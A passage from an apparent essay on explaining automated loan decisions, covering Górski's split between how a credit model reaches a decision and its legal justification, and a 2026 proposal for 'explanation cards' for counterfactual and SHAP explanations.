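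Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. On this view, lenders should give a legal justification for a decision as well as explain how they reached it. For example, the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess applicants on relevant and accurate information about their finances, so a justification would connect the decision to that standard.

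Such a justification would probably be more useful to an applicant than a list of percentages, but a lender could write a good one for a refusal that the model produced for some other reason. Górski wants the justification in addition to the technical explanation, which reduces this risk only if the technical explanation is faithful.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) makes the more modest proposal that each explanation come with a card stating in plain language what the user can and cannot conclude from it, based on mathematical guarantees. The paper develops one card for counterfactual explanations of loan decisions and another for SHAP in medical diagnosis. The SHAP card presents several explanations to show how stable they are, and indicates whether the scores are connected to the prediction. It can do the latter only if the model has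 no strong interactions, so it is least useful for the models that are hardest to explain.
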